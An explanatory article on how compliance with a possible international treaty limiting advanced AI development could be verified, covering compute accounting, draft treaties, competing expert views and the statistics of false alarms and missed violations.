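# Verifying an international treaty on advanced AI development: detection, false alarms and missed violations

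## What an AI treaty would forbid and what a verifier must find out

In a treaty on advanced AI development, states would agree to limit how they and the companies under their jurisdiction build and use the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. No such treaty exists, though researchers have drafted several. Each draft faces a problem familiar from arms control. A state that holds back while a rival secretly continues may end up weaker, so it has little reason to sign or keep complying unless it can tell what the rival is doing. Checking that all parties follow the agreed rules is usually called verification. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, that verification could be crucial to whether states make and keep such agreements. The verifier is whoever does the checking,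 whether an international body, a single state or a group of states. The inspected party is the state or company being checked.

### Training, chips and the counting of operations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for turning an input, such as a question, into an output by multiplying and adding. Developers set the parameters by training the model. A program feeds the model a batch of text or other data, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next batch. Running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write software, is called inference.

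Both kinds of work run on AI chips, processors that perform enormous numbers of multiplications side by side. The common yardstick is the H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, and treaty drafts express the size of other hardware in H100-equivalents. A single multiplication or addition on such a chip is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of operations that go into a model during training is its training compute. (This is a count, like kilometres travelled. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, operations per second.)

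There are two ways to arrive at the count. From the side of the model, a standard rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion word fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. From the side of the hardware, the count is the number of chips, times their speed, times the running time. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs manage perhaps two-fifths of that, so 5,000 of them would need about five weeks for the same model. The two counts ought to agree, and a good deal of AI verification comes down to checking whether they do.

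An AI model depends on computation, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can easily copy and carry out of a building on a drive. Computation requires chips, which are expensive physical objects that use a lot of electricity and come from a supply chain with very few producers. The small number of producers is the main reason treaty proposals start from hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit which holds that powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. MIRI's *Summary* of its own 2024 study of verification methods explains that many data centres train no AI and that the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

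Governments already act on the same logic unilaterally. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under American licence. It also reports that the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again in November 2026, this time also for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Export controls like these govern where chips go and who may use them. Treaty verifiers would also have to establish what the chips are used for, including those inside the exporting country.

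Limiting computing power has two weaknesses as a way to control AI. First, computing power is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, as MIRI concedes. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to get the same ability, so a limit that binds today will bind less in a few years unless someone lowers it. Second, most chips that run AI can also train it, so a verifier cannot check an owner's claim to be doing only inference by inspecting the hardware alone.

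### Four kinds of rule

The easiest rule to state is a cap on training compute, which would forbid any party to train a model with more than a given number of operations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of this type. It draws on principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and presents the cap as a way to bring about a global moratorium on dangerous AI development.

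A halt and a cap are more similar than they sound. Inspectors cannot observe "progress in AI" directly, so a halt needs a countable proxy, and the obvious one is a cap low enough that nobody can train a model stronger than those already in use. A halt also tends to restrict research, since better algorithms would otherwise let developers build stronger models while staying under the cap.

A capability ceiling directly forbids models that can do the things people fear, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, however few operations were used to train them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that US Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November 2026 for Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds human ability), which would be a domestic capability ceiling. Enforcing a ceiling depends on tests that can show whether a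 model has crossed it, but MIRI judges that as of 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

The mildest rule lets parties train what they like but requires them to declare runs above a certain size. The only violation is failing to report. States might combine this rule with conditions on release. In an example from Baker and colleagues, developers would have to test how much a frontier model widens access to weapons of mass destruction and, if the results indicated unmanageable risk, address it before deploying the model at scale. Declarations also matter under the stricter rules because they give the verifier claims to check.

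These differences matter less to the verifier than one might expect. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the work is the same under any rule. The verifier must establish which models, data and code the inspected party used, then run the required tests on them. They also distinguish checking compliance with a limit from judging whether the limit is right. A verifier might show beyond doubt that a model stayed below a set number of operations or a set score on a risk test, but it would still need a separate analysis to know whether that limit was the right one for keeping people safe.

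### A draft agreement as a concrete case

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft, with commentary, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its purpose is a halt: the drafters want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Under its general terms, parties register every cluster of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents, accept monitoring of those clusters and admit inspectors. (The team later changed its definition of a cluster, which bears on the search for hidden chips.)

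Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary eight-chip servers, and universities and medium-sized companies own machines of that size. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster performs about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, so it would need about thirty years to train the 100-billion-parameter model described above. A threshold so far below the frontier makes sense if one worries that many small clusters could be combined into a large one, or that better algorithms will allow capable models to be trained with little computation. MIRI names both distributed training and algorithmic progress among the core challenges for verification. But a threshold this low also makes the register much longer, and most entries would belong to people with no interest in building frontier AI.

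The low threshold also limits how far the technical literature applies to the draft. Baker and colleagues analyze only large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running for several months. They think states could eventually verify compliance for projects of that size, given a good deal of research that nobody has yet done. That conclusion does not automatically apply to a cluster more than a hundred times smaller.

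*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes many of the numbers in its draft treaty as best guesses that would need further study before they were fixed. It says that in practice several agreements would probably cover the subject, and that details might be set outside the main text. It cites the precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves the specifics of nuclear inspections to arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

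### What the verifier has to establish

Whatever the rule, someone has to turn "is this party complying?" into questions that evidence can answer. Baker and colleagues divide it into four:

- Did the inspected party produce its declared models and outputs in the way it claims?
- Do the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require?
- Does declared work account for all the use of the data centres that the verifier knows about?
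- Does anyone have hidden AI data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for a violation?

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁵ operations, and a company declares a single run of 8 × 10²⁴ on 10,000 H100s at a known site. The verifier has to establish that the run took place as described and that the model the company hands over came from that run, not a larger one. It also has to check the model against the treaty's rules. For the cap, it only needs to compare the run's operation count with the limit, but if the treaty set a capability ceiling, it would need to put the model through a programme of tests.

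Even if everything so far is in order, the verifier still knows rather little. At 40% of peak speed, the declared run takes about three weeks. In three months the same chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the declaration covers roughly a quarter of what they might have done, and the remainder would be enough to break the cap twice over. The company would presumably say the rest was inference for its customers. Compute accounting means checking such claims until declared work explains all the computation the chips could have done. The verifier can use logs, rerun samples of the declared work, or rely on monitoring devices in and around the chips.

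A verifier can check a party's declaration for discrepancies, but an undeclared site gives it no claim to test. Even a flawless audit of every known data centre would not show whether chips are hidden elsewhere. The verifier must instead reason from the absence of signs, which is weaker evidence unless it has good grounds for thinking that signs would have turned up.

In their RAND analysis, Baker and colleagues look for verification methods that would work against a state determined to conceal its violations and would also keep models, data and code confidential, since no government will expose its best AI systems to theft by a rival. These two requirements make the task harder than a domestic audit. The analysis is a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, and it draws on existing literature, 18 expert interviews and the researchers' own work. They say that many of the technologies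 they discuss do not exist yet or have never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or false alarm, is a finding of a violation where there is none. For example, sensors at a declared data centre might record power use typical of training, and the verifier might report a prohibited run when the chips were running a weather simulation. A false negative, or missed violation, is a violation that the checks fail to flag. For example, a party might train a prohibited model at a site the verifier doesn't know about, and the year's inspections might report no violations.

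If a model stays below the compute cap but still turns out to be dangerous, the fault lies in the treaty's rule rather than in verification, because no violation took place. Baker and colleagues note that a party may also turn inspectors away, and that states could treat this as a violation in itself or presume, as in nuclear non-proliferation, that it conceals a more serious one. That presumption deters parties from refusing inspections, but it can also cause false alarms, because a party that keeps inspectors out to protect military or commercial secrets will look just like one hiding a prohibited training run.

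### Where things stood in December 2026

Governments had by then agreed on almost nothing that a verifier could check. In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and binds no other state (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

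The United States and China held their first talks on AI during the September round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments formalized the arrangement later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit. In the Chinese account, reported in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), it includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

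It is unclear whether that round took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (roughly, "US-China AI dialogue takes the stage") gave the date as the 27th, but neither government appears to have published an account of it. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in the readout.

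The public accounts of these talks include no limits on development or ways of checking them. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

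The incident channel comes closest to raising a question of compliance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. 玉渊谭天, a Chinese commentary account with ties to the state broadcaster, argues in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "what the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss") that the two sides need binding terms on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen when a party fails to do so.

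## The main views on whether compliance could be verified

No one has tried to verify an AI treaty, so arguments about whether it would work are based on engineering designs, older treaties and estimates of what a cheating state could hide. Some researchers think engineers could make a treaty verifiable within a few years. Others think a determined state would always evade the checks. Some think good checks are possible but would expose so much that governments would refuse them. Others put little weight on inspection and would rely on espionage and the threat of sabotage. Some of the disagreement arises because these people often have different treaties in mind.

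### Verifiable once the equipment exists

Even the optimists do not claim that states could confidently verify limits on AI development today. Baker and colleagues think states could become able to do so by building six "layers", which are largely independent ways of catching a violation. Each layer, once fully built, should be able to verify compliance alone, with the others as backups if it failed.

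One layer uses security features inside the chips. Each chip would log traces of its own work, and the verifier would analyze the logs without access to the model itself. This could leave the smallest margin of error, but the verifier would have to trust the hardware, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Two more layers use devices attached from outside. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, so the verifier could check it against the declared work. Sensors would measure quantities such as power draw, which analysts could use for compute accounting. States could fit some of these devices to chips already in use. The remaining layers depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence services.

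The case for layers is partly arithmetic. If each of the six had an even chance of catching a given violation and their failures were independent, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. The even chance is just an illustration, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three personnel layers unclear. But the layers are not fully independent. A small, loyal staff who lie well would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so a state that picks its people carefully weakens two layers at once. If those two always failed together, all six would miss the violation once in 32 times.

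Baker and colleagues also expect that the chip features and external devices will remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. The personnel layers need much less preparation. A treaty signed soon would therefore rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative in 2025, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, technicians would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. The states would also build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyze the results without revealing their secrets to each other.

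The Oxford group compares what states could verify now with what they could verify after five years of serious work. It judges that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, for instance in a joint research institution. They could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could in five years. For agreements on detecting and responding to an AI emergency, the group's assessment changes from "no" to "maybe". Verification of rules on AI in weapons would improve only from "very limited" to "limited", because armies do not want foreigners examining the software in their weapons.

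Harack and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification hard. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with almost no loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions, but it has to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

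*AI 2040* gives the most detailed picture of a working deal. It is a scenario, known as Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

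In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the plan's writing, describes how verification would work. The two governments would take joint control of the concentrated supply of new chips. They would trace existing chips through customer records and move them to licensed data centres that the other side may audit. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take a year or two to prepare, and he has recommended grants to organizations that are developing it. The search wouldn't have to find every chip. Plan A estimates that it would trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

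The equipment would be cheap by industry standards. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1% on the cost of each new data centre. They also report that the team behind the plan sees only a 5 to 20% chance of anything like it happening. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. That doubt is about whether governments would sign, not whether the monitoring would work. The team also has doubts about the monitoring. In *additional research for plan a*, it calls its model of covert projects a best guess, says that its members had different intuitions about them, and admits to "substantial uncertainty".

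Some people who are unsure whether anyone should slow AI down still want the monitoring technology. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the US government to speed up work on tools that would let mutually distrustful parties make agreements, while also recommending that the United States extend its lead over China. Chinese scholars have also joined the effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) present approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary. They are more cautious than the Oxford group, saying that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

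### Too easy to hide and too hard to inspect

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

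Dodge and Hochberg's main argument is that arms control works by counting things and capping their number, and that AI offers nothing suitable to count. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find the same inventory in either case. States compete over chip-hours, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these can be inspected or capped.

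They also think American companies would obey the treaty because domestic courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. In their view, China would sign to slow the leader down. As evidence that controls on chips are already leaky, they cite a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found that at least eleven entities had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

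This evidence is weaker than it looks. Dodge and Hochberg propose strict export controls on hardware, cloud access, software and talent, and they blame today's leaks on lax policing. If governments could track chips well enough to keep them from a rival, the same tracking would help a verifier find them. The parallel is imperfect, since an exporter can refuse a sale without entering China. Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty, but by their own account the other parties knew about the breaches and lacked the will to respond, so the failure was in enforcement rather than detection.

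Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss network taps, power sensors or reruns of declared work, so they leave most of the optimists' technical case unanswered. According to a closing note, the section containing their technical arguments grew out of one author's conversation with Anthropic's model Claude, which wrote most of the section before the authors edited it.

A stronger technical objection comes from people who are more frightened of AI than Dodge and Hochberg are. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argues that researchers may well discover and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. The commenter thinks limits on giant data centres would only delay this, and so proposes restricting the spread of research itself, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant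 replies that this would not be enough, because if both governments learned of such an algorithm, each could use it in secret and the other would have no way to know.

Alexander concedes much of this. Once someone can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, he writes, a deal that doesn't rely on trust becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He and the sceptics agree that this point will come but disagree about how soon. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress for this reason, and aims to finish what it needs the deal for within a decade or two.

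Training spread over many sites raises the same question of timing. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralized run so far at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, even though high chip prices and export restrictions gave people good reason to try. That run used AI chips at several sites, not ordinary computers. The figure is reassuring for now, but it doesn't show how fast the gap will close. Harack and colleagues assume that decentralized training works, which seems the safer basis for a treaty meant to last.

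### Inspections that reveal too much

Even if the devices work, a government might refuse to let them in. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, develops this objection for AI. He starts from an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because access that reassures a rival also shows the rival where to strike.

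Compliance is easier to verify for some technologies than for others. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so a state can check them from a distance. A fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big industrial sites that draw a lot of power, but a single site may serve paying customers, academic research, intelligence analysis and the army.

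A monitor checking whether a training run stayed below a threshold might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which buildings are used for national-security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. Even a series of bare confirmations that a laboratory is within the rules can reveal the timing of its experiments. The inspected party also has to worry about what a rival could infer from stored data years later, with better AI.

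Daley's central claim is that these problems worsen one another. A party that fears espionage restricts what inspectors see, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive access, which renews the fear of espionage. If Daley is right, a better monitoring instrument can make agreement harder.

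The mechanism is plausible, but Daley doesn't show how strong it is, and better monitoring has sometimes had the opposite effect. Harack and colleagues, for example, say new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles.

The technical researchers take the danger seriously. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and centralize power. Harack and colleagues' jointly checked data centre is meant to let each side learn only the answer to a compliance question. Daley wants the same property, which he calls filterability. It would let the inspected party confirm what a monitoring channel collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but thinks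 it remains conjecture whether a whole regime could achieve this against a hostile state. The two sides disagree about how likely a research programme is to succeed, but both want someone to run it.

Plan A would instead require AI companies to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, while keeping customers' conversations private. If companies accepted this, it would resolve much of the concern about commercial secrecy, because monitors can't steal information that is already public. It would do less to protect the secrets of an intelligence agency that uses the same data centre.

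### Espionage and sabotage in place of inspectors

If inspections are so hard to agree on, states might do without them. The best-known version of this idea is mutual assured AI malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 and modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such a project is easier to sabotage than to build.

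The approach has three advantages. Each state relies on its own intelligence services and hands nothing over, which avoids Daley's spiral of access and suspicion. It also doesn't require a signature from a rival who may intend to cheat. Finally, the projects it aims to deter are currently housed at some of the most conspicuous industrial sites in the world.

Its main weakness is a lack of information. Harack and colleagues judge unilateral monitoring "of limited use" for rules on computation, because no state can reliably learn from outside what another state's computers are doing. They accept that satellites and spies can reveal broad features of an AI programme, such as investment in chips and power. A state relying on deterrence may therefore be able to tell that a rival has built something enormous, but before sabotaging it, the state would need to know whether the chips were training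 a new model or only serving customers. It may act too late if it waits for certainty, but if it acts on suspicion it may attack a commercial data centre, and the owner's government will not excuse that as a mistake.

Late detection makes this worse. Daley observes that if a regime detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it provides information but no warning. Sabotage would also be too late by then, because bombing the data center would not destroy copies stored elsewhere.

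Inspection and deterrence can also support each other. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six layers, but note that its findings are harder for third parties to check. Kokotajlo wants inspections and a threat to destroy the data centres built under the deal if it collapses, so that nobody restarts the race with much more computing power than before. With inspection data, a nervous government could also learn that a suspicious site is harmless before doing anything drastic. Dodge and Hochberg instead favour denying China the chips, which requires no agreement with it.

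### How the answer changes with the treaty's aim

The proposed treaties differ in what they would restrict, though much of the argument so far has treated them as one. Under MIRI's draft treaty for a halt (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and dangerous research. Plan A proposes a managed slowdown in which permitted AI keeps improving. Daley's reference case is an early-warning agreement. Parties would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let others monitor it, but they could make their models as capable as they liked.

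A hidden project matters far more under a halt than under a slowdown. If a state conceals 1% of the world's AI chips and everyone else has stopped training, its project is the largest in the world and, given enough time, will surpass the most advanced AI built before the halt. If the declared projects are still using half of the world's chips for research, the hidden one has a fiftieth of their computing power and may never catch up. Kokotajlo's confidence about covert projects applies to a slowdown of this kind, not to a long halt, where the sceptics' points about small runs and better algorithms are strongest. A halt that covers research is also harder to verify, because research can take place in conversation and leave no trace in a data centre.

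A party that exceeds a compute cap by a tenth gains little, so missing that violation would matter little. A run ten times over the limit is much more serious, but it is also much harder to hide. The large-scale monitoring that Baker and colleagues analyze suits a cap set close to today's frontier. MIRI's proposed halt also covers far smaller clusters, so someone could accept everything Baker and colleagues argue and still consider that halt unverifiable.

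An early-warning treaty requires less of the parties, and a missed violation does less damage because the cheater gains surprise rather than a monopoly on progress. But detection has to be faster. Exposing a violation of a cap can still do some good afterwards, whereas an early warning has failed if it arrives when the model is finished. Dodge and Hochberg object that China would use a treaty to hold the United States back, but this objection is much weaker against a treaty that doesn't restrict development. Their other objection still applies, since American companies might declare their runs while Chinese companies did not.

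Daley says his proposal makes sense only for states that expect a technological lead to be temporary. A state that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance will not want to warn anyone, and better instruments will not change that.

### Where the views part

With the aim settled, five disagreements remain, and evidence could narrow most of them.

- **Hidden chips.** Plan A requires that searchers find nearly all chips and that a project on the rest be too slow to matter. Sceptics doubt one or both.
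- **The use of known chips.** Baker and colleagues and the Oxford group rely largely on unproven equipment. It has to catch false declarations without giving away the secrets that Daley worries about.
- **Deployed models.** Perfect records of training would not settle what a model does once it is in use. Dodge and Hochberg's example of the legal brief and the phishing campaign applies here. So does Daley's point that a model can gain abilities from extra computation while it answers, with no new training run for anyone to declare.
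- **Tolerable error.** Tests can estimate how often a method misses violations or raises false alarms. Daley argues that governments then decide how much of that risk to accept, and that a treaty's opponents can present any conceivable evasion as proof that the treaty is unverifiable.
- **Trust in reports.** Somebody has to decide whether an odd reading is a bookkeeping error or the edge of a covert project, and whether to tell anyone. Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel keep sensitive methods secret but release its conclusions and uncertainty ranges. People outside the panel would then depend on its choice of what to release.

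## How false alarms and missed violations trade off

Daley says governments must decide how much error to accept. To do so, they need to know how often a check gives the wrong result. The statistics for this are well established because the same problem arises in other searches for something rare with an imperfect instrument, such as medical screening.

### One noisy measurement

Suppose a verifier uses power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre did in a month, then subtracts the amount the operator declared. The difference should be zero at an honest site, but meters are slightly inaccurate and the electricity a chip uses per operation depends on the work, so honest sites show small differences in both directions. For illustration, assume these differences follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 100 units, so about two-thirds of them lie within 100 units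 of zero. Assume also that a certain violation adds 200 units. Differences at a violating site then follow the same curve centred on 200, and a difference of 150 could come from either kind of site.

The verifier has to choose a threshold above which a difference counts as an alarm. Under these assumptions the choice works out as follows:

| Alarm threshold (units) | Honest sites that set off an alarm | Violations missed |
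|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36% | 5% |
| 100 | 16% | 16% |
| 164 | 5% | 36% |
| 233 | 1% | 63% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed violations. No threshold makes both errors small, because the two curves overlap too much. To reduce both, the verifier has to measure more precisely. If better meters cut the standard deviation to 50 units, a threshold of 100 would give false alarms at 2.3% of honest sites and miss 2.3% of violations.

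Inspectors can reduce some of the error in a measurement by repeating it and averaging the results. Averaging four independent readings halves the standard deviation of the random error. In the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes random error, which repetition reduces, from systematic error, which stays the same from one measurement to the next. A systematic error that makes a meter read 3% low this month will make it read 3% low next month too. Inspectors can estimate a systematic error by measuring something whose true value they know. For an AI data centre, that could be a test program with a known number of operations.

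### When violators are rare

A 5% false-alarm rate means that 5% of honest sites set off an alarm. People often take it to mean that 95% of alarms are correct, but if nearly all sites are honest, most alarms can be false.

Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 sites, two of which are violating it, and the verifier runs a power check on all of them. The check detects 90% of violations and raises a false alarm at 5% of honest sites. (These numbers are illustrative too.) On average, it will flag 1.8 of the two violators and about 50 of the 998 honest sites, so only 3.5% of the roughly 52 alarms will be true.

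The general formula is

share of alarms that are true = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of sites in violation), d the detection probability and f the false-alarm probability. The base rate matters as much as the quality of the test. If 20 of the 1,000 sites were violators, 27% of alarms would be true. If the verifier used the same check only at sites where good intelligence already suggested a one-in-ten chance of a violation, 67% would be true. This is an argument for challenge inspections, which begin from a suspicion about a particular site. An alarm from a routine sweep of every site is much weaker evidence, even when the instrument is the same.

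Nobody knows the base rate of violations for an AI treaty, since none has ever been in force. The rate would also depend on how well the treaty worked. If monitoring deterred all cheating, every alarm would be false, so a long series of false alarms would not show that the monitoring was useless.

If a site passes the check, its chance of being a violator falls from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 4,700. But the other parties care whether anyone has got away with a violation, and there is a 19% chance that the check misses at least one of the two violators.

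### Adding a second test

The usual remedy for too many false alarms is to test the flagged sites again by other means. Suppose the verifier reruns samples of the declared work at each of the 52 sites, and that this check detects 90% of violations and raises false alarms at 2% of honest sites. If its errors are independent of those of the power check, it will confirm 1.62 of the 1.8 true alarms and about one of the 50 false ones. The share of alarms that are true rises from 3.5% to 62%. But because the verifier now acts only when both checks raise an alarm, its chance of catching a violator falls from 90% to 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

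A verifier that worries more about missed violations could run both checks everywhere and act on an alarm from either. The detection rate would rise to 99%, but about 69 honest sites would come under suspicion instead of one.

All these figures depend on the checks failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that ten honest operators keep faulty records of what their chips did. Both checks compare the site with its records, so both raise an alarm at all ten. Even if each check keeps the same overall error rates as before, about 12 alarms now remain after the second round, and only 13% of them are true. Detection also falls if whatever hides a violation from the power check hides it from the rerun check too. Acting on either alarm then detects 90% of violations instead of 99%, which is no better than using one check.

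Some of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe as largely independent share weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews have a weakness in common, as do network taps and power sensors. Data from the taps and sensors would probably go to a small computing cluster that each side trusts, and if one side secretly controlled that cluster, neither layer would be reliable. Nobody can confidently multiply the layers' failure rates together until researchers have tried the same deceptions against several layers at once.

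How many false alarms are tolerable depends partly on how burdensome the second test is. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of nuclear safeguards, wants inspectors to accept more false alarms. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) argues that people have put up with very sensitive airport screening since the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they think the added safety justifies an occasional false alarm. The comparison works as long as an alarm leads to something like a bag search, which takes a few minutes and involves no accusation. If every alarm sent a foreign inspection team into a company's data centre, 50 false alarms in each round would soon overwhelm the inspectors and exhaust the parties' patience.

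### Repeating the test

A monitoring regime would run for years, so even a test with a low false-alarm rate would eventually flag many honest sites. If an honest site is tested monthly with a 1% false-alarm rate, its chance of passing all 120 tests in ten years is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. It therefore has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. Across 1,000 honest sites, the verifier would face about ten false alarms every month.

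The verifier could compensate with a higher threshold. To hold an honest site's ten-year risk of a false alarm to 5%, it would need a monthly false-alarm rate of about 0.04%, or one in 2,300. On a bell curve, that means raising the threshold from 2.3 to 3.3 standard deviations. The smallest violation that a single test could detect with 95% probability would then grow by about a quarter.

Repeating a check also raises the chance of catching a violation. If a monthly check has only a 20% chance of catching a continuing violation, and each month's result is independent, the verifier has a 93% chance of catching it within a year. Within three months the chance is only 49%, and a prohibited training run may be over by then. Repetition doesn't help when there is a permanent gap in coverage. If a meter doesn't cover one of the site's power lines, every check will miss a violation on that line.

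### The targets nuclear inspectors use

The IAEA has worked with these trade-offs for decades. It first sets the size of violation that matters, which it calls a significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

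The IAEA also aims to detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity within a set time. The 2001 edition of its glossary gives this as one month if the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon, three months if it is still inside used reactor fuel, and a year if it needs further enrichment. These periods roughly match how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts.

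Finally, it chooses error rates for its statistical tests. In 2001 it used a detection probability of 90% where it wanted a high level of assurance and 20% where a low level would do, and it usually held false alarms to 5% or less. The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50% and gives 1% as a typical false-alarm probability. The agency's outside advisers, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, recommended 90 to 95% detection with less than 5% false alarms, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

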